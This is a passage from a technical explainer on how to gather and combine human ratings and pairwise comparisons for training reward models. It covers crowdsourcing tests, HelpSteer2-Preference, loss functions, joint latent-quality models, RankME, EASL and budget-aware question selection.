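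| Task | Items | Direct comparisons | Converted ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in photos | 10 | 225 | 275 | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 10 | 305 | 195 | 0.083 |
| Search results | 20 | 630 | 370 | 0.187 |
| Piano notes | 10 | 265 | 235 | 0.514 |
| Misspelled words | 8 | 184 | 204 | 0.657 |
| City distances | 16 | 408 | 392 | 0.750 |
| All tasks | 74 | 2,017 | 1,671 | 0.003 |

The combined result is strong evidence that the formats differ on at least one task, but only the age task shows a significant difference by itself, and it may account for much of the combined result. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more for subjective tasks, among which they count ages, taglines and search results. This is doubtful because a person's age has a correct answer, and the differences for taglines and search results aren't significant.

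A high p-value doesn't prove that the formats are equivalent. The twenty search results form 190 pairs, with fewer than two converted ratings per pair on average. The test ignores any pair with fewer than two judgments in either format, so it could easily miss a real difference. It also treats all responses as independent, although each worker gave several, which could make the p-values too low.

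Shah and colleagues published two conflicting error rates for sorted scores on the city-distance task. The high p-value for this task supports the lower, revised rate, because a test with about 400 results in each format would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in their first paper.

### Splitting comparisons into approvals

Developers who want to use comparisons with a method such as KTO often convert in the other direction, splitting each pair into an approved winner and a disapproved loser. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* documents a function for this in TRL, a software library for training language models. Each resulting example has a prompt, one answer and a label of "True" or "False", as shown in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

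Splitting a pair into one approved and one disapproved answer works well when one is right and the other is wrong. For example, one of the library's sample pairs asks what colour the sky is, and "It is blue" is preferred to "It is green". Splitting mislabels an answer when both are good or both are bad, as discussed in the section on KTO.

Splitting the five comparisons from the four-score example gives ten labels. A gets three approvals, D gets three disapprovals, and B and C get one of each. Half of the labels are approvals, as they would be for any set of pairs, however good or bad the answers were.

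A developer who still has the original scores can avoid this by applying a threshold to them directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to scores of high magnitude. If the threshold is 3 and the weight is the distance from it, A counts twice as much as B, C or D. This weighting restores some of the difference between A and B, but it again assumes equal steps between grades.

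## Collecting ratings and comparisons together

A developer who hasn't collected any data yet doesn't have to convert one kind of judgement into the other, and can ask raters for more than one kind. There are three main ways to do this. The table uses the two answers about boiling an egg from the first section:

| Scheme | What the rater might give |
|---|---|
| Rating answers side by side | A gets 92 and B gets 71, with both on the screen |
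| Comparing with a stated strength | A is slightly better than B |
| Giving both judgements | A and B both get 5, and A is slightly better |

Ratings given side by side record how good each answer is, and the rater can adjust one score after considering the other. A graded comparison records how much better one answer is than the other, but not how good either one is. Asking for both takes longer, but the comparison can show which answer is better when both get the same score.

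### HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons together for HelpSteer2, and published the comparisons later as HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, scored each answer on the five attributes, and then chose one of seven options. Six were for marking either answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the seventh was for marking neither as valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Annotators also explained their choice in writing.

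Under the guidelines, "slightly better" was for minor differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" was for cases such as one correct and one incorrect answer. If two answers seemed otherwise equal, annotators had to prefer the shorter one.

Scale AI, a data annotation company, gave each pair to three to five annotators. The researchers coded the choices from −3 to 3, with no zero, and processed them in three steps:

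1. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair.
2. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs.
3. They averaged the three, rounded the result and dropped the pair if it came to 0, as it did for 22%.

This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured with the same weighted Cohen's kappa as for the ratings, was 0.49 for the raw choices, 0.84 after the second step and 0.88 after the third.

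As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, much of this rise is automatic. If five annotators tossed coins to decide which answer was slightly better, at least three would pick the same one, so keeping the three most similar judgements would produce perfect agreement from random choices. Training results are better evidence for the filtering. The paper's best reward model without further adjustments scored 93.7% on RewardBench. Keeping the pairs with widely spread judgements lowered this to 92.7%, and also using all the judgements of each pair lowered it to 92.3%.

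### Preferences between answers with equal scores

The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. Some of this correlation is expected, because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting and may have wanted to be consistent.

When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions than ratings. But "consistent" means only that the processed preference wasn't zero, which often happens by chance. If annotators choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always agree. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 raters per answer, which gives a chance rate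 of about 40%.

The true rate could differ, because pairs with equal scores may have had more or fewer annotators than average. The rule about shorter answers could also have produced consistent preferences that have little to do with quality. A better test is whether training on both the ratings and the comparisons works better than training on the ratings alone.

The order of the answers may have influenced both judgements. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and helpfulness scores tended to be higher for the second answer too. The researchers can't rule out that stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

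### Three losses for graded comparisons

The margin loss and the weighted loss from the previous section can also use a stated preference strength, with $m$ now set to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues call the weighted loss the scaled loss, and compare both losses with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. As before, $\Delta r$ is the winner's predicted reward minus the loser's.

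Suppose annotators called one answer much better, but early in training the model gives it a reward 1 lower than the other answer's. Later the model gives it a reward 3 higher. The table shows each loss at both times, along with its push, which is how fast the loss falls as $\Delta r$ rises:

| | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss ($\Delta r = -1$) | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| Early push | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
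| Later loss ($\Delta r = 3$) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Later push | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Early on, the margin and scaled losses have almost equal values, but the scaled loss pushes more than twice as hard. If annotators had called the answer only slightly better, the early push would have been 0.88 under the margin loss and 0.73 under the other two. The margin loss therefore corrects a mistake about a large difference only 11% more strongly than a mistake about a small one, while the scaled loss corrects it three times as strongly. The margin loss also keeps pushing on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap.

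Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to annotators' errors, because people are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the difference is slight.

### Ratings against comparisons on the same answers

The researchers could now compare the two kinds of training on the same prompts and answers, with each kind of judgement collected for its purpose. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for every reward model. Regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Training on comparisons gave these results:

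| Loss | Comparisons only | Regression first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best comparison model therefore scored 0.3 points below regression, and the best combination scored 0.7 points above it. The order of training mattered. Training on comparisons first and then with regression gave only 92.2%, perhaps because the comparison model's rewards were far outside the 0-to-4 range of the ratings.

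A control run repeated the second stage with comparisons derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings. This gave 92.9%, no better than regression alone, so the gain to 93.7% probably didn't come just from the extra training or the change of loss. This is some evidence that the direct comparisons contained information the ratings lacked.

These gaps are very small. If all 2,985 RewardBench prompts counted equally, 0.3 points would be about nine prompts and 0.7 points about 21. For each setting, the researchers also tried three learning rates and evaluated up to four saved versions of the model, then reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing the best of several attempts can create differences this large. When they removed training prompts that might overlap with the benchmark, the combined model scored 93.3%. The results suggest that neither format has a large advantage on these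 data, but they can't establish which is better, and the evidence that combining them helps is tentative.

Later benchmarks don't settle the question. Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B, the released version of the combined model, did worse than guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench (covered in the section on score prediction). INF-ORM, which was trained on comparisons, did better there, but the two models had different training data, so this isn't a matched test.

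The annotators' written explanations didn't improve accuracy. A model trained to write an explanation before choosing an answer scored 88.1%, and one trained to give only the choice scored 90.0%.

### One latent quality for both judgements

One can fit ratings and comparisons at once, rather than training on them in turn, by maximizing a joint likelihood. This method assumes that every item has a single latent quality, and finds the qualities that make all the judgements together most probable. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) developed such a method for image and video quality in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*.

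For comparisons they use the Thurstone model. If $q_i$ is the quality of item $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in how people perceive one item, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Ratings depend on the same qualities through a straight line. In a simplified form, if $m_{ik}$ is rater $k$'s score for item $i$,

$$a\,m_{ik} + b = q_i + \varepsilon_{ik},$$

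where $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is normal noise with standard deviation $c\,\sigma$. The constants $a$ and $b$ convert grades into units of quality, and $c$ is the noise in ratings relative to comparisons. The method then solves

$$\max_{q,a,b,c}\; P(\text{comparisons}\mid q)\; P(\text{ratings}\mid q,a,b,c)\; P(q),$$

where $P(q)$ is a prior that keeps the qualities from drifting apart. The researchers set $\sigma$ to about 1.05, so that 75% of people choose the better of two items that are one unit apart.

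The straight line assumes equal steps between grades. It fitted well in two tests, where average ratings correlated with the comparison scale at 0.98 for compressed videos and 0.90 for distorted images, although some of the worst images departed from the line. The raters in these tests used continuous scales, so the assumption may fit a five-point scale for chatbot answers less well.

### How a few ratings fix the scale

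Comparisons alone don't determine where zero falls on a quality scale, and the scale's unit depends on how noisy people's choices are. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fix the zero by giving an undistorted reference image a quality of 0. Chatbot answers usually have no perfect reference, but ratings can fix the zero instead.

Suppose comparisons show that answer A is one unit better than B, and B is two units better than C. If raters give A an average of 4.5 and C an average of 3, the three units between A and C equal 1.5 rating points. One unit is then half a point, so B should get a 4, although nobody rated it. Rating one answer fixes the zero of the comparison scale, and rating a second also fixes the size of its unit. With so few ratings, an error in either average would change B's score.

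Ratings can also connect groups of items that raters never compared with each other. This matters for chatbots because comparisons are usually between responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores have their own unknown baseline. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found the same problem in one of Shah and colleagues' crowdsourcing experiments, where people judged ages in photos. The comparisons formed unconnected groups, so they couldn't produce a common scale on their own. Combining them with the ratings produced one, and raised the rank correlation with the true ages from 0.81 for ratings alone to 0.88.

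In a simulation with ten observers, comparisons that connected all the items gave a typical error of 0.200. Two unconnected groups of comparisons, combined with incomplete ratings, gave almost the same error (0.207) in about the same total time. For chatbots, each prompt would need at least one rated answer, unless a reward model can estimate the prompt's level from similar prompts. Raters would also have to apply the same standard to every prompt.

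### Which judgement is noisier

The joint model's estimate of the noise ratio $c$ depends on the task. It was 1.5 for the videos and 1.24 for the distorted images, meaning ratings were noisier than comparisons, but 0.8 for another image dataset. In the crowdsourcing experiments it ranged from 0.76 for ages to 1.74 for piano notes.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest running a pilot study and choosing comparisons if $c$ is above 1 and ratings if it is below. This rule ignores time and the fact that a comparison has only two possible results. Under the calculation in the section on information, one comparison of two equally good items tells more about their difference than one rating of each if

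$$c > \sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25.$$

This is a sensible threshold for long chatbot answers, where reading takes most of the time and one comparison takes about as long as two ratings. In the image experiment, a comparison took 3.4 seconds and two ratings took 15.4 seconds. Adjusting for this lowers the threshold to about 0.59, so comparisons were the better use of time in that experiment.

### RankME

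In RankME, raters see outputs from several systems together and give each one a number, so that the numbers also rank the outputs against each other. The method builds on magnitude estimation, in which raters score texts relative to a reference text with a fixed score. If the reference has a score of 100, raters give 200 to a text they consider twice as good. The scale has no upper limit.

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested it on short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Three crowd workers judged each of 300 outputs. The table shows the reliability of their judgements, measured with an intraclass correlation:

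| | Likert, 1 to 6 | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The middle column helps separate the effect of changing the scale from that of showing the outputs together. For naturalness, each change added 0.15 to reliability. For overall quality, most of the gain came from the scale.

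These figures are for workers who judged one criterion per task. When workers judged all three criteria at once, reliability for overall quality was only 0.10 with RankME, and Likert scores were the most reliable for informativeness. Judging the criteria together also made the scores for naturalness and quality correlate, which resembles a halo effect. Task design therefore mattered at least as much as the rating scheme.

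The outputs came from the E2E NLG Challenge. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the challenge's organisers also used RankME to evaluate its 20 main systems and a baseline. Workers saw five outputs for the same input at a time and could give ties. The size of the numbers may not be essential for such rankings, since in the original study an algorithm that used only wins, losses and ties ranked the three systems in the same order.

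### EASL

EASL, short for Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels, also shows several items together, but it chooses which ones to show. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, represent each item's value with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that both start at 1. After a score $s$, rescaled to the same range, they become

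$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + s, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1-s).$$

The item's estimated value is the peak of the distribution, $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$. After scores of 0.8 and 0.6, $\alpha$ is 2.4 and $\beta$ is 1.6, so the estimate is 0.7. With these starting values, the estimate always equals the average of the scores, so any gain in accuracy must come from which items people score and what they see beside those items.

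In each round, EASL selects the 20% of items whose values are most uncertain. It shows each of these with four others, favouring ones with similar estimates, and a person scores all five. However, its measure of uncertainty ignores disagreement between scores. An item scored 0 and then 1 ends up with the same distribution as an item scored 0.5 twice, although the first needs more attention.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme had crowd workers judge how common 150 verbs were and how liberal or conservative 150 political statements were. EASL needed about two scores per verb to match the accuracy of three separate scores, and four per statement to match six. The experiment doesn't show how much of this reduction came from seeing items together and how much came from the way EASL selected them.

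They also analysed the rankings of the five items as comparisons. This ordered the items as efficiently as EASL but gave them values that were too close together. In one set of examples, the most liberal statement had a reference value of 100 and the most conservative had 0. EASL gave them 91.9 and 7.4, while the comparisons gave 75.8 and 29.9. Stretching the comparison values to fill the scale wouldn't work in general, because a set of only liberal statements shouldn't cover the whole range.

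### Choosing the next question

A developer who can collect both kinds of judgement can use ratings to find the promising items with little effort, then use comparisons to separate the best of them. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses a simple version of this method for images that record the direction of light. People first rate every image against a reference on a four-grade scale. They then compare only the pairs that the ratings left ambiguous, so the comparisons refine the order within a grade without changing the order of the grades.

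Combining ratings and comparisons doesn't always help. Fageot and colleagues simulated judgements of 100 items. When they chose pairs at random and counted all items equally, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture. The mixture did better when they gave the most weight to accuracy on the best items and used earlier ratings to choose which pairs to compare. In one such test, a weighted correlation with the true values rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with the mixture, even when one format received only a tenth of the budget. The total budget was equivalent to 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, which is far more than most developers could collect.

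*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for finding the best $k$ items within a budget. At each step, the method collects either a thumbs rating or a comparison, which can differ in cost and accuracy. It keeps an estimate of each item's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is, and sets a cutoff that $k$ items should exceed on average. It then calculates how far each selected item might fall below the cutoff and how far each rejected item might rise above it. It chooses the next question expected to reduce the total of these possible errors most per unit of cost.

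For example, suppose two selected items have estimated qualities 0.1 and 2 above the cutoff, each with a standard deviation of 1. The expected shortfall is 0.35 for the first and 0.008 for the second, so the method concentrates on the first.

A simpler rule is to ask whichever question is most likely to improve the selection immediately. But one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or one comparison, often can't change the selection, so the rule may assign no value to any question. Goldberger and Rudi use it only near the end of the budget, when each answer can guide few later questions.

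Their first version favoured ratings too much. A thumbs-up on one item can also be evidence that all the items are better than expected. This reduces the uncertainty about every item but doesn't help to choose between them. They corrected this by letting the cutoff move with the items' qualities.

The method beat the existing alternatives in simulations, including some where evaluators differed in bias and accuracy, but Goldberger and Rudi didn't test it with people. It would suit a developer who wants to pick the best answers for fine-tuning. A developer who also wants to know whether those answers are good enough to use would need the information about overall quality that the correction removes.
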